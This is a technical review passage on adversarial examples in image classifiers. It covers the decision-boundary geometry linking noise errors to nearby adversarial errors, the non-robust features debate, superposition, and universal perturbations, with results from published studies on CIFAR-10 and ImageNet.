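If the error rate is 1% at σ = 0.1, the nearest error is 0.23 away, because Φ⁻¹(0.01) is −2.33. The typical length of the noise is σ times the square root of the number of coordinates, which for the 3,072 coordinates of a CIFAR-10 image is 0.1 × 55.4 = 5.54. The nearest error is therefore about 24 times closer than a typical noisy image, the same ratio that the √d calculation gave earlier. In three dimensions, the noise would have a typical length of only 0.17, which is less than the distance to the error.

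Making errors under noise much rarer moves the nearest error only a little farther away. At the same σ, the nearest error is 0.31 away when the error rate is 0.1% and 0.48 away when the rate is one in a million. Ford and colleagues calculate that even with very heavy noise, σ = 0.6, the error rate would have to be below 10⁻¹⁵ to keep errors more than 5 away. A change of that length is still almost invisible on an ImageNet photograph.

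### Tests on trained networks

Ford and colleagues tested whether trained networks behave like this. For each test image, they found the σ at which the network misclassifies 1% of noisy copies. They then searched for the nearest error with projected gradient descent (PGD), which takes repeated small steps along the gradient and pulls the image back whenever the perturbation exceeds the size limit. On CIFAR-10 they compared an ordinary network, one trained on noise, and one that Aleksander Madry and colleagues had trained adversarially. On ImageNet they used an ordinary and a noise-trained Inception v3, because no robust ImageNet model was publicly available.

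Most of the results lay close to the line that the formula predicts. Each plotted point is the median of 50 images, though, so the agreement holds for typical images, and individual images can be far off. For a photograph of a panda, the formula predicted that the nearest "miniature poodle" error would be at a distance of 0.246, and a targeted attack found one at 0.189. An untargeted attack found an "indri" (a kind of lemur) error at 0.024, about a tenth of the predicted distance. An estimate based on one wrong class can therefore miss a nearer boundary with another.

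The adversarially trained network departed furthest from the line, with its nearest errors farther away than expected from its errors under noise. The departure may be larger than the plot suggests, since the search stopped at a distance of 1. Noise training and adversarial training both increased tolerance of noise and the distance to the nearest error, but noise training increased tolerance more, while adversarial training increased the distance more. A flat boundary fixes the ratio between the two quantities, so adversarial training must have changed the boundary's shape as well as moving it away.

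Madry and colleagues' adversarially trained MNIST network is a clearer exception. It resists small ℓ∞ perturbations but classifies only 78.2% of images correctly under Gaussian noise with σ = 0.3, compared with 96.9% for an ordinary network. Under "pepper" noise, the figures are 27.5% and 81.4%. This is probably because the network learned to threshold the pixels, treating each as either black or white. Thresholding removes small changes to the nearly black-and-white digits but not large ones. Ford and colleagues accept that this network violates their flatness assumption.

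### What the isoperimetric inequality bounds

A second result in the paper needs no assumption about the boundary. If the model misclassifies a share μ of the noisy copies of an image, with μ below one half, then by the Gaussian isoperimetric inequality the median distance from a noisy copy to the nearest error is at most −σΦ⁻¹(μ). This bound is the same expression as before, and the median equals it when the error region is a half-space. For a given error rate under noise, a flat boundary therefore gives the largest possible median distance, and any other shape gives a smaller one.

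The inequality applies to noisy images and does not limit how far the clean image can be from an error. A classifier could be right about everything within 5.71 of a clean image and wrong about everything beyond. With σ = 0.1 and 3,072 coordinates, about 1% of noisy copies would fall outside that radius. A typical noisy copy would be 5.54 from the clean image and only 0.17 from an error, which is within the bound of 0.23. The clean image would be 5.71 from the nearest error, so it would have no adversarial examples in the usual sense. Only the third premise, that real boundaries are nearly flat, rules out such a case.

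Ford and colleagues also compared five trained networks with the bound. They made 1,000 noisy copies of each test image, ran 200 steps of PGD from each copy, and took the median distance to an error. These medians were already close to the maximum the bound allows. A defence meant to protect noisy images therefore has to make errors under noise extremely rare. For example, a median distance of 0.5 with σ = 0.1 requires an error rate of at most about 3 in 10 million.

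### Errors far from the true boundary

If adversarial examples were just ordinary errors that an attacker had found, one might expect them to resemble the mistakes a model makes without an attacker. Kindermans and Staats (2022), in *When adversarial examples are excusable*, tested this on artificial 60×60 greyscale images of curves, where the task is to decide whether the curve crosses itself. A program draws each curve from a list of numbers, its latent code, and computes the label from the curve's coordinates, so the correct answer is always known. The images the program can draw form the data manifold, and perturbing an image's pixels almost always moves it off the manifold.

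The latent code can also be used to measure how hard a picture is to classify. Kindermans and Staats changed the code until the true label flipped, and used the size of the smallest change they found as the distance to the true class boundary. A curve that almost touches itself is close to this boundary and is hard for people to classify too.

A ResNet-34 trained on 66 million pictures, each used once, reached 98.75% accuracy on test images. Its errors were mostly hard cases. Of the misclassified pictures, 53% were within 0.01875 of the true boundary, the smallest distance tested, compared with 6% of all pictures. But pixel perturbations with an ℓ2 length of 0.15, which are very hard to see, reduced its accuracy to 12.86%. The pictures it misclassified under attack were about as far from the true boundary as pictures in general, and many had curves with an obvious crossing.

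When Kindermans and Staats restricted the attack to changes in the latent code, so that every altered picture stayed on the manifold, accuracy fell only to 94.8% at the most harmful size. They recomputed the true label after each attack so that they didn't count an error when a curve had really gained or lost a crossing. Latent and pixel attacks can't be matched for size, because lengths in latent codes and in pixels measure different things. But increasing the latent changes further didn't make the attack more successful, since large changes often produced easier pictures.

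This is good evidence against reading Ford and colleagues' title as a claim about errors on clean images. A model can make very few errors on clean test images, nearly all of them excusable, and still have adversarial examples almost everywhere. The evidence doesn't undermine their argument, though, because its first premise is about errors on *noisy* images, which are also off the manifold.

Kindermans and Staats added Gaussian noise with σ = 0.08 to the training pictures, and accuracy under the same pixel attack rose from 12.86% to 92.84%. Most of the remaining errors were on pictures near the true boundary. Ford and colleagues would expect this improvement. By the half-space formula, an error 0.15 away from a picture corresponds to an error rate of about 3% on copies with this much noise, so a network that classifies nearly all noisy copies correctly should withstand the attack.

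Leaving the data manifold also can't fully explain why adversarial examples cause errors. Random perturbations leave the manifold too, yet they cause far fewer errors than optimised perturbations of equal length. Kindermans and Staats report this difference even for their noise-trained networks. A nearby, roughly flat decision boundary explains why only a few directions off the manifold are harmful.

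### What random sampling misses

The half-space picture also has an awkward consequence for anyone who wants to find adversarial examples by sampling. Sutton, Zhou and colleagues (2023), in *How Adversarial Attacks Can Disrupt Seemingly Stable Accurate Classifiers*, prove that if a flat boundary passes at distance ε from an image with n coordinates, and random perturbations come from a ball of radius δ around it, the chance that one of them crosses is at most

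½(1 − ε²/δ²)^(n/2).

For a CIFAR-10 image and perturbations of up to twice the minimal length, this probability is as negligible as in the earlier calculation for random directions. Even at ten times the minimal length, it is about 1 in 10 million. A model can therefore pass many random tests even when there is an error close to the image.

Sutton and colleagues then tested trained networks. For the three smaller datasets they trained a separate network on each pair of classes, and for ImageNet they used two existing networks with 1,000 classes. For each test image, they searched along the gradient direction for a perturbation that caused an error, up to an ℓ2 length of 5. When they found one, they drew 2,000 random perturbations at several multiples of its length. The table gives the share of these attackable images on which at least one of the 2,000 draws caused an error. For the smaller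 datasets, the figures are medians over class pairs.

| Dataset | Attackable | Noise at 2× | Noise at 5× | Noise at 10× |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 90.0% | 0.2% | 2.6% | 40.6% |
| Fashion-MNIST | 53.0% | 0.1% | 13.4% | 57.4% |
| German traffic signs | 77.0% | 0.4% | 5.1% | 36.1% |
| ImageNet, ResNet50 | 94.2% | almost none | almost none | 2.5% |
| ImageNet, VGG-19 | 97.1% | almost none | almost none | 1.4% |

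The low figures at twice the attack's length agree with the theorem, but the high ones at ten times its length don't. If the boundary were flat and at the distance the attack found, 2,000 random draws at that length on a CIFAR-10 image would have at most about a 1 in 5,000 chance of causing at least one error, yet they caused at least one on 40.6% of the images.

The attack probably overestimated the distance. It computes the gradient only once, at the original image, and moves in a straight line, so it can easily miss a closer error in a slightly different direction. If the true boundary were at 61% of the distance found, 2,000 draws would include at least one error about half the time. The boundary may also bend, or other classes may be nearer in the ImageNet tests.

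For two images that Sutton and colleagues describe in detail, the results under noise also suggest a closer error than the gradient attack found. Noise of length 19.41 changed the classifier's answer for a picture of a cat in 83 of 2,000 draws. Ford and colleagues' formula converts that rate into a distance of 0.61 to the nearest error, while the attack needed a perturbation of length 1.94. For a picture of an aeroplane, noise of length 3.92 changed the answer in 4 of 2,000 draws, which gives a distance of 0.20, compared with 0.39 for the attack. The two images aren't a fair sample, because noise succeeded on both.

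Ford and colleagues' method avoids the sampling problem by making the noise longer than the attack, until errors are common enough to count, and then calculating how near the boundary must be. For this to work, the noise length has to grow with the square root of the number of coordinates. Sutton and colleagues' bound then stops shrinking as images get larger, so the two results use the same geometry in opposite directions. Estimating a 1% error rate takes about a thousand draws, whatever the image size.

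The extrapolation is the weak point because noise 24 times longer than the attack samples the boundary far from where the attack crosses it, and the MNIST network shows that the two regions can behave differently. Noise is still a useful check on proposed defences. Ford and colleagues tested several published defences for ImageNet, including JPEG compression and random resizing, that had appeared to work only because they stopped attackers from computing useful gradients. None improved the network's accuracy on noisy images.

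### Training on noise

Noise training worked very well for Kindermans and Staats and moderately for Ford and colleagues, but Goodfellow and colleagues had found almost no benefit on MNIST. Part of the difference is the length of the noise. Goodfellow and colleagues trained with noise no larger than the attack, which rarely gets near the boundary. Kindermans and Staats used noise with a typical length of 4.8, 32 times the attack's length of 0.15.

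However, training with long noise isn't enough by itself to prevent attacks. Sutton and colleagues trained their CIFAR-10 networks with noise of up to ±1 on every coordinate. This noise has a typical length of 32, while their attacks had an average length of about 1. Over nine class pairs, the average share of attackable test images stayed at 90%, while average accuracy on clean test images fell from 93.3% to 84.1%.

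That share counts any successful attack up to a length of 5, so it might not reflect a real increase in distance. But the average length of the successful attacks hardly rose either, from 0.91 to 1.01, and with the weakest noise, up to ±0.1, it dropped to 0.51. This drop doesn't necessarily mean that the errors moved closer, since a single-step attack may work better on a network with smoother gradients.

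The amount of data plausibly explains why the outcomes differ so much. Each pair of CIFAR-10 classes has 10,000 training images, compared with 66 million curves. Ford and colleagues' network had the same difficulty, as it was almost perfect on noisy training images but wrong on 22.5% of noisy test images. Noise training can move the boundary away from new images only if the network learns to classify new noisy images correctly.

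Noise training works less well on larger images. When Kindermans and Staats doubled the width and height of their images and doubled the attack's length to match, the noise-trained network's accuracy under attack fell from 92.84% to 88.52%. They don't expect the method to scale indefinitely, and they think networks trained on an ImageNet-like dataset would still be vulnerable to adversarial examples, even with more and cleaner data.

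### How far adversarial training narrows the gap

Adversarial training addresses the harmful directions directly, and it has reduced the gap between noise and attack much further. *VanillaBench* (Bunzel, 2026) compiles results for 186 adversarially trained models, published between 2018 and 2024, from the public leaderboard RobustBench, which tests every model with AutoAttack, a standard combination of four attacks. The most robust CIFAR-10 model correctly classifies 93.6% of clean images and 75.28% of images under attack with an ℓ∞ budget of 8/255. The averages over 98 models are 87.5% and 53.4%.

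These results don't include accuracy under random noise, but they limit how large the gap between accuracy under noise and accuracy under attack can be. Noise within the budget is a perturbation an attacker could choose, so a model's accuracy under noise can't be lower than its accuracy under the worst possible attack. Accuracy under noise is also unlikely to be much higher than accuracy on clean images. If AutoAttack finds nearly all the errors within the budget, the most robust model's accuracy under noise is between about 75% and 94%, and its gap is at most about 18 percentage points, compared with about 34 for the average model. Song and colleagues' ordinary ResNet had a gap of 87 points at the same budget.

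On ImageNet, where the leaderboard uses a budget of 4/255, the average adversarially trained model scores 73.1% on clean images and 46.7% under attack. By the same reasoning, its gap is at most about 26 points.

*PRBench* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2025) is a benchmark of accuracy under noise that compares methods designed for random perturbations with adversarial training. Its leaderboard has 229 models, covering seven datasets and ten architectures. *Probabilistic Adversarial Training* (2026) uses the same kind of measure, "probabilistic robustness", which is the probability that a random perturbation fails to fool the model. A model can score high on this measure and still make errors close to the original image. If the decision boundary is flat, an image classified correctly under 99% of Gaussian noise draws at σ = 0.1 has an error only 0.23 away.

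Adversarial training lowers accuracy on unperturbed images. Bunzel finds that the CIFAR-10 models in the 8/255 group are on average 7.6 percentage points less accurate on clean images than ordinary models with the same or a similar architecture. Adversarial training also doesn't help with every kind of image change. On CIFAR-10 images with the most severe contrast change, Ford and colleagues measured 55% accuracy for their adversarially trained network and 86% for the ordinary one.

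## How an optimised perturbation hides a class

The distance to the decision boundary determines how small a successful perturbation can be. An attacker can move the picture towards that boundary by lowering the true class's score or raising another class's score, since either change reduces the margin between them. Menn, Feng and Lee (2022), in *Searching for the Essence of Adversarial Perturbations*, call these effects masking and generation. A masking pattern weakens the evidence for the true class by adding a faint negative of something in the picture, such as the outline of a shark. A generation pattern adds new evidence for a different class, such as stripes on a cat.

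Suppose a classifier gives a photograph of a dog scores of 5 for dog, 3 for cat and 1 for ship, so the margin between dog and cat is 2. Each row of the table shows the effect of a perturbation that changes only the scores named in that row.

| Perturbation | Dog (true) | Cat | Ship | Margin |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 5 | 3 | 1 | 2 |
| Masking: dog −2.5 | 2.5 | 3 | 1 | −0.5 |
| Generation: cat +2.5 | 5 | 5.5 | 1 | −0.5 |
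| Both: dog −1.25, cat +1.25 | 3.75 | 4.25 | 1 | −0.5 |
| Both: dog −2.5, ship +2.5 | 2.5 | 3 | 3.5 | −1 |

Lowering the dog score alone could not make the classifier answer "ship", because cat would still score higher than ship. A targeted attack therefore usually needs generation, unless the target class already ranks second.

Combining masking and generation also takes a smaller perturbation than using either alone. Suppose the pixel changes that lower the dog score don't affect the cat score, and vice versa, and that both scores respond equally strongly. The mixture that produces "cat" then consists of two perpendicular changes, each half as long as the change needed with masking or generation alone. The mixture's ℓ2 length is therefore √(½² + ½²) ≈ 0.71 times the length of that single change. An attack that follows the gradient of the margin finds such a mixture automatically.

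### Recognisable shapes in averaged perturbations

A perturbation made against a single network usually looks like static. Menn and colleagues suspected that it contains recognisable shapes, hidden because gradients are noisy and because each network relies on only some of an object's features. If so, averaging over many networks should cancel the noise and fill in the missing parts.

In *Investigating Human-Identifiable Features Hidden in Adversarial Perturbations*, Menn, Feng and colleagues (2023) tested this on 200 ImageNet photographs from 20 classes. They made ten copies of each photograph for each of 270 networks, added slightly different Gaussian noise to each copy, and averaged the 2,700 perturbations from the attacks. The averages from untargeted attacks show the photographed object in negative.

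The researchers then reversed the sign of these averages, rescaled them to the brightness and contrast of ordinary photographs, and asked people to pick the original class from the list of 20. Twelve people judged each image. For perturbations made with the basic iterative method, participants were right 80.7% of the time on average, excluding the best and worst scores in each group, compared with 5% for guessing.

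VGG-16, which was not among the 270 networks, named the class of 56% of the same perturbations and 38% of those from each of two other gradient attacks. It named the class of only 4.5% to 5.5% of perturbations made against a single ResNet-50, no better than guessing. The researchers did not clip the pixel values, because clipping would itself have imprinted the picture's bright and dark areas on the perturbation. The same kind of negative also appeared in smaller tests when they averaged perturbations from two attacks that search without gradients.

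The averaged perturbations are also much better at fooling networks that weren't used to make them. To compare perturbations fairly, Menn and colleagues kept only the sign of each coordinate's change and set its size to 0.02 (about 5/255), so all the perturbations had the same size in every norm. The table shows accuracy on the 200 photographs, with the optimised perturbations made by the basic iterative method.

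| Network tested | Clean | Random signs | Made on ResNet-50 | Averaged over 270 networks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | 83.0% | 82.0% | 0.0% | 13.0% |
| BN-Inception | 81.5% | 83.0% | 64.0% | 16.5% |
| DenseNet-121 | 83.5% | 83.5% | 58.5% | 10.5% |
| VGG-16 | 79.0% | 79.5% | 67.5% | 12.5% |

VGG-16 could recognise nothing in the perturbations made on ResNet-50, yet they fooled ResNet-50 on every photograph. So a perturbation doesn't need visible content to fool one particular network. Averaging over many networks keeps what they have in common, which is the part that people recognise and that transfers to new networks.

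### Removing parts of the perturbation

Menn and colleagues tested whether the recognisable shapes cause the errors by splitting each averaged perturbation along the outline of the photographed object. The part inside the outline, applied alone, lowered the four networks' average accuracy from 81.8% to between 32% and 37%, depending on the attack. The background part lowered it only to between 61% and 69%, even though it covered slightly more of the image.

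Making the background part stronger hardly helped it fool the classifier. A version of the experiment without the added Gaussian noise used a larger change per coordinate, 0.1. Accuracy stayed above 61% with the background part but fell to as low as 11% with the object part.

The split divides the perturbation by position rather than pattern, so even static inside the outline counts as recognisable. Position can't be the whole explanation, because random signs at 0.02 also covered the object and did almost nothing. But the optimised static on the object might still contribute to the damage. The 2022 paper addresses this more directly by setting every value of below-average magnitude to zero, which leaves a cleaner shape. The simplified perturbation still made ResNet-50 classify a wallet as a mailbag, but Menn and colleagues show only examples and give no success rate.

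Generation is harder to see. When the researchers attacked a photograph of a Siamese cat with "tiger" as the target, the averaged perturbation turned the fur orange, strengthened the stripes and changed the eyes from blue to orange. A hen attacked towards "cock" gained a larger and redder crest. The classes in each pair are similar, so the perturbations for different networks make much the same changes. There are many ways to make a car look more like a snake, so for such pairs the perturbations differ between networks and cancel out, and their average shows little. Menn and colleagues think this is also why targeted perturbations transfer less readily than untargeted ones.

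Some evidence suggests that people respond to these patterns too. Menn and colleagues cite an experiment by Gamaleldin Elsayed and others in which targeted perturbations, made using several networks with a simulated retina, lowered people's accuracy by about 10% when they saw the images for 60 to 70 milliseconds. *Adversarial Examples and the Deeper Riddle of Induction* (2020), a philosophical paper, describes another experiment, in which people were shown a choice of labels and guessed which one a computer would give an adversarial image. They did well above chance on most of the images.

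### Patterns that predict the class but that people do not use

Some perturbations that fool a single network look like static, so recognisable shapes can't explain why they work. Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues (2019) argue in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features* that optimised perturbations exploit patterns that predict the class but that people don't notice or use.

They define a feature as any function f that turns an image x into a number, scaled to have mean 0 and variance 1 over the dataset. With two classes labelled y = +1 and y = −1, a feature is useful if y·f(x) is positive on average. It is robust if that average stays positive when an attacker perturbs every image, within the budget, to make y·f(x) as small as possible.

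Suppose a feature that measures an animal's shape has an average of 0.8, and an attacker can shift it by at most 0.1. The feature is robust because its average can fall only to 0.7. Another feature measures a faint texture and has an average of 0.3, but the attacker can shift it by 0.5, so its average can fall to −0.2. The texture helps the network classify clean images, but under attack it can count as evidence for the wrong class. Ordinary training rewards only accuracy on clean images, so it doesn't discourage the network from using the texture.

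To test whether such features exist in real images, Ilyas and colleagues trained a network on pictures with labels that look wrong to people:

1. They trained an ordinary ResNet-50 on CIFAR-10.
2. For each training image, they chose a target class, either at random or by always taking the next class in the list.
3. They perturbed the image until the ResNet-50 assigned it to the target class, with an ℓ2 budget of 0.5. Spread evenly, that is a little over two steps per coordinate on the 0–255 scale.
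4. They replaced the image's label with the target class, so that a picture of a dog might now carry the label "frog".
5. They trained a new network from scratch on these relabelled images alone.
6. They tested the new network on ordinary test images with the correct labels.

They repeated this with an ℓ2 budget of 3 on Restricted ImageNet, which groups some of the ImageNet classes into nine broad ones such as dog, bird and fish. The table shows accuracy on ordinary test images.

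| Training images | CIFAR-10 | Restricted ImageNet |
|---|---|---|
| Original images and labels | 95.3% | 96.6% |
| Perturbed, random target as label | 63.3% | 87.9% |
| Perturbed, next class as label | 43.7% | 64.4% |

The last row is the strongest evidence because its labels are always the next class, so the visible content predicts them perfectly. Every dog, for example, is labelled "frog". A network that learned this rule would get almost every ordinary test image wrong. The new CIFAR-10 network instead gave the true class for 43.7% of test images and the next class for only 16.2%. It had mostly learned from the perturbations, and what it learned also worked on unperturbed images.

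Ilyas and colleagues repeated the experiment with perturbations made on an adversarially trained network, which small changes rarely fool. This time, the new network gave the true class for 5.8% of test images and the next class for 65.5%, so it had learned the visible rule. Perturbing and relabelling alone therefore can't explain the original result.

They also made the opposite kind of training set, with images rebuilt to keep the features that an adversarially trained network uses and, as far as possible, no others. A network trained on these images in the ordinary way classified 85% of clean test images correctly, and 48% under attack with an ℓ2 budget of 0.25. Ordinary training on the original images gave 95% and 4%. With the same training method, how easily a network is fooled therefore depends partly on its training images.

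### Objections and replies

The online journal *Distill* published several responses to the paper, along with the original team's replies. In *Robust Feature Leakage* (Goh, 2019), the concern is that a perturbation could also carry faint traces of robust features. With random targets, the visible content is unrelated to the label, so even a faint trace of the target's ordinary appearance would help a new network. Goh trained a linear classifier on the relabelled images using only ten features known to be robust, and it reached 23.5% accuracy on the ordinary CIFAR-10 test set. (Goh compares this with 88%, but that is the Restricted ImageNet result. The CIFAR-10 figure is 63.3%.)

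When the label was always the next class, the same method gave 6.8%, below the 10% expected from guessing. Goh concludes that non-robust features plausibly account for most of the accuracy in that version. Ilyas and colleagues reply that they had designed that version to rule out this kind of leakage.

In *Learning from Incorrectly Labeled Data*, Wallace (2019) shows that a network can learn from wrongly labelled images even when they haven't been perturbed. He trained a network on CIFAR-10 for two passes through the data, reaching 63.1% test accuracy, and had it label the training images. He then trained a new network on only the 18,768 images the first had got wrong, keeping the wrong labels, and it reached 49.7% accuracy on ordinary test images. Wallace sees both results as distillation, in which one network picks up what another has learned by training on its answers. Even a new network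 trained on clothing pictures labelled by a digit classifier recognised digits with 91% accuracy.

This makes perturbations seem less uniquely strange, but it doesn't explain them away. The original team replies that the experiment works across different architectures, so the new network must be getting features from the first network, not a copy of its weights. If those features didn't predict the class in ordinary images, the new network would fail on the test set.

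*Adversarial Examples are Just Bugs, Too* (Nakkiran, 2019) presents probably the most informative objection. Nakkiran changed the attack to push one ResNet-18 towards the target class while keeping ten others on the correct answer. This removes whatever the networks have in common, the opposite of averaging over them. The table compares his perturbations with ordinary ones under the same budgets on CIFAR-10. The last two columns show how often a network trained on the relabelled images predicts the true class and the next class.

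| Attack | Fools its own network | Fools a new network | True class | Next class |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary, ℓ∞ 8/255 | 99.6% | 52.1% | 23.7% | 40.4% |
| Nakkiran's, ℓ∞ 8/255 | 98.6% | 0.8% | 2.5% | 75.9% |
| Ordinary, ℓ2 2.5 | 99.9% | 82.5% | 33.2% | 27.3% |
| Nakkiran's, ℓ2 2.5 | 99.3% | 1.7% | 2.8% | 70.8% |

Nakkiran's perturbations almost always fool the network they were made for but hardly ever fool others, and a new network learns nothing useful from them. Patterns that don't predict the class can therefore fool a network as reliably as predictive patterns of the same size. The original result is also weaker with the ordinary ℓ∞ attack, because the new network followed the visible content more often than the perturbations.

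He also constructed a task with no fragile features to exploit. Each image is all black or all white, with a little pixel noise, and 10% of the labels are wrong. On a scale from −1 for black to 1 for white, a simple linear classifier withstands changes of up to 0.9 per coordinate. But when a ResNet-18 was trained until it had memorised nearly all the wrong labels, a change of 0.01 altered its prediction for almost every test image. Stopping the training after one pass through the data avoided the problem.

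Engstrom, Ilyas and colleagues (2019), in *Discussion and Author Responses*, accept that such "bugs" exist and say they never claimed otherwise. They argue that fixing the bugs would not be enough, because standard attacks also exploit useful features. They add that Nakkiran's result supports their explanation of transfer, since a new network also fails to learn from perturbations that don't transfer. They had trained five architectures on the relabelled images, and the ResNet-50's adversarial examples most often fooled the architectures that learned most from those images.

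Menn and colleagues suggest, as a partial explanation, that the new network learns from recognisable features of the target class in the perturbations. This fits the random-target version, where Goh found leakage. It fits less well when the label is always the next class, because the original image, which is at full strength, then predicts the label just as well as the faint features in the perturbation.

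### Where the feature account and the geometric account differ

The feature account is compatible with a flat boundary. Ilyas and colleagues analyse two normally distributed classes for which the best classifier is linear. If the coordinates vary independently, the classifier weights each coordinate in proportion to its class average divided by its variance.

Suppose one coordinate averages 1 for the positive class and −1 for the negative class, with a standard deviation of 1. A second averages 0.1 and −0.1, with a standard deviation of 0.1. Either one alone classifies 84% of images correctly, and together they reach 92%. The classifier gives them weights of 1 and 10, so a typical positive image scores 1 × 1 + 10 × 0.1 = 2. Lowering the first coordinate by 0.3 reduces the score to 1.7, while lowering the second by the same amount reduces it to −1. The boundary is flat, and it is close to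 the images because the classifier uses a measurement with small values that predicts the class.

In this model, adversarial training makes the classifier rely less on such faint measurements. Ignoring the second coordinate would lower accuracy on clean images by 8 percentage points, which may partly explain why adversarially trained networks are less accurate. Training on noise could work similarly, since noise obscures faint features before strong ones.

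The accounts differ over the direction of the boundary. Ford and colleagues' formula gives the same distance to the boundary whether crossing it means changing a predictive pattern or a quirk of one network, so it can't predict whether a perturbation will transfer to other networks. The feature account predicts that perturbations transfer when networks have learned similar features, and that a new network can learn from these perturbations. Nakkiran's comparison supports this link, although networks could also share quirks that don't predict the class.

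Daniely and Mehalel's theorem supports the geometric account because its short perturbations work on untrained networks, where learned features can't be the cause.

If adversarial examples came only from overfitting, enough clean data should remove them, but under the feature account they should persist as long as faint patterns help with classification. Kindermans and Staats' network was still easy to fool after training on millions of curves, each used only once. This makes overfitting an unlikely cause there, but it doesn't show that the perturbations exploited useful features.

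*Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Superposition* (Gorton and Lewis, 2025) proposes that the cause is how networks store features. A network can represent more features than it has units by giving each feature a direction in the space of unit activations, which is called superposition. These directions can't all be perpendicular, so activating one feature slightly activates others. If 50 unrelated features each overlap with a target feature by 0.1, raising each by 0.1 raises the target by 50 × 0.01 = 0.5. A perturbation that does this would look like static because it mixes many unrelated patterns.

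They tested the idea on small networks that had to represent 100 features with only 20 units. Networks with more superposition were generally easier to attack, except when the features had settled into opposite pairs. Adversarial training reduced superposition. In ResNet-18 networks trained on ImageNet, they could measure superposition only indirectly, by how well a second network could reconstruct the activations from a few features at a time. The reconstruction was better for more robust networks, as they would expect if those had less superposition. They couldn't change superposition directly in these networks, so they can't say how much of the networks' vulnerability it causes.

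Gorton and Lewis suggest that a new network can learn from the perturbations in the relabelling experiment because these contain overlapping combinations of useful features. For this to work across architectures, features would presumably have to overlap in similar ways in different networks.

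## One learned pattern for many images

The attacks described so far compute a new perturbation for each image, while a universal perturbation is one pattern used for all images. *Universal adversarial perturbations* (Moosavi-Dezfooli, Fawzi and colleagues, 2016) showed that such patterns can fool deep networks trained on ImageNet.

They look for a pattern v, of size at most ξ in a chosen norm, that changes the classifier's answer when added to at least a share 1 − δ of natural images x. With δ = 0.2, the answers for x and x + v must differ on at least 80% of images. They call the share of images whose answer changes the fooling ratio. It differs slightly from the attack success rate used elsewhere in this report because it also counts images that the network misclassified before the attack.

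### Learning the pattern and testing it

The algorithm builds the pattern from many small corrections:

1. Start with a pattern of zeros.
2. Add the current pattern to the next training image. If the network's answer changes, move on to another image.
3. If the answer stays the same, find the shortest extra change that carries this image across the decision boundary, and add that change to the pattern.
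4. If the pattern now exceeds the size limit, replace it with the nearest pattern within the limit.
5. Keep going through the training images until the pattern fools the desired share of them.

Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues used 10,000 training images to make patterns for each of six networks, then tested each pattern on 50,000 validation images not used to make it. They limited each pattern's size to 2,000 in ℓ2 or 10 in ℓ∞, on the 0–255 pixel scale. Both limits are about 4% of the size of an average image in the same norm, and the resulting patterns are almost invisible.

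| Network | Fooling ratio, ℓ2 limit 2,000 | Fooling ratio, ℓ∞ limit 10 |
|---|---|---|
| CaffeNet | 85.6% | 93.3% |
| VGG-F | 87.0% | 93.7% |
| VGG-16 | 90.3% | 78.3% |
| VGG-19 | 84.5% | 77.8% |
| GoogLeNet | 82.0% | 78.9% |
| ResNet-152 | 88.5% | 84.0% |

The patterns fooled the classifiers at most 2.4 percentage points more often on the training images than on new ones, so they had hardly overfitted. Even a pattern learned from only 500 images, fewer than one per ImageNet class, fooled GoogLeNet on more than 30% of new images.

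These networks are from 2016 or earlier, and the algorithm was a first attempt. In *CD-UAP*, Zhang, Benz and colleagues (2020) replaced the image-by-image corrections with gradient steps averaged over batches of images. With the same ℓ∞ limit of 10, they raised the fooling ratio from 78.3% to 93.7% on VGG-16 and from 84.0% to 90.2% on ResNet-152.

Training a network on universal patterns made it only a little harder to fool. Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues made ten patterns for VGG-F, added them to half of its training images and trained it for five more passes. A new pattern made for the retrained network fooled it on 76.2% of images, down from 93.7% before retraining. After a second round, the figure rose to 80.0%.

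### Random noise of the same length

For CaffeNet, Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues compared their universal pattern with random vectors of the same ℓ2 length, 2,000. The universal pattern changed the network's answer on 85% of validation images, while the random vectors changed it on 10%. They also rescaled a perturbation made for one randomly chosen image, the sum of the perturbations for all the training images, and the average ImageNet picture. All three fooled the network far less often than the universal pattern at comparable lengths.

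The same experiment gives a rough estimate of how much longer a perturbation must be to work on many images instead of one. By the paper's estimate, random noise would need a length of about 20,000 to fool the network on a typical image. Dividing by √d, which is about 388 for images of this size, gives a length of about 50 for a perturbation made for that one image. The universal pattern is about 40 times as long as this image-specific perturbation, but only a tenth as long as the noise. The factor of 40 may be too high, because the algorithm finds a pattern within the length limit, not necessarily the shortest one that works.

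### Why one direction can serve many images

In a linear classifier, adding a fixed pattern changes each class's score by the same amount whatever the image is. With two classes, this isn't enough for a universal perturbation, because a pattern that pushes cats towards "dog" also pushes dogs further into "dog". With 1,000 classes, a pattern that strongly raises one class's score can fool the classifier on every image outside that class.

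Deep networks seem to behave somewhat similarly. Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues recorded which label GoogLeNet gave to most images of each class after they added a universal pattern. The classes fell into separate groups, and most classes within a group went to the same label. Nobody had chosen these dominant labels in advance. The researchers suggest that the labels occupy large regions of the space of images, which would make them easy to reach from many different images.

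One pattern can cross many boundaries only if those boundaries also face in related directions. To test this, the researchers took many validation images and found the shortest perturbation that moved each one to the boundary. This perturbation runs along the normal, the direction perpendicular to the boundary at the point it reaches. They scaled every normal to length 1, placed the normals side by side in a matrix and computed its singular values.

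Singular values show how many independent directions a set of vectors effectively spans. The first corresponds to the axis that captures the most of the set, the second to the perpendicular axis that captures the most of what remains, and so on. If all the normals were parallel, only the first singular value would be above zero. The values fall slowly for randomly chosen directions, but they fell quickly for CaffeNet's normals, so a few axes account for much of how its boundaries are oriented.

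The researchers then drew a random vector of length 2,000 from the space spanned by the first 100 axes. It fooled the network on nearly 38% of images that they hadn't used to find the axes, compared with 10% for random vectors in the full space.

A rough calculation gives a similar figure. If a normal lies entirely within those 100 dimensions, the cosine between that normal and a random vector in the same dimensions is typically 1/√100 = 0.1. A vector of length 2,000 then moves the image about 200 along the normal, in either direction. If the boundary is 50 away, the vector crosses it about 40% of the time. The close match is partly luck, since the same calculation predicts almost no errors for noise in the full space, where the actual rate is 10%. Some images are presumably much nearer the boundary than is typical.

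The singular values show that the boundaries share a few axes, but not that most images have to move the same way along them, because reversing any of the normals leaves the singular values unchanged. The dominant labels give a reason why most images would move the same way. Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues offer the shared axes as only part of the explanation.

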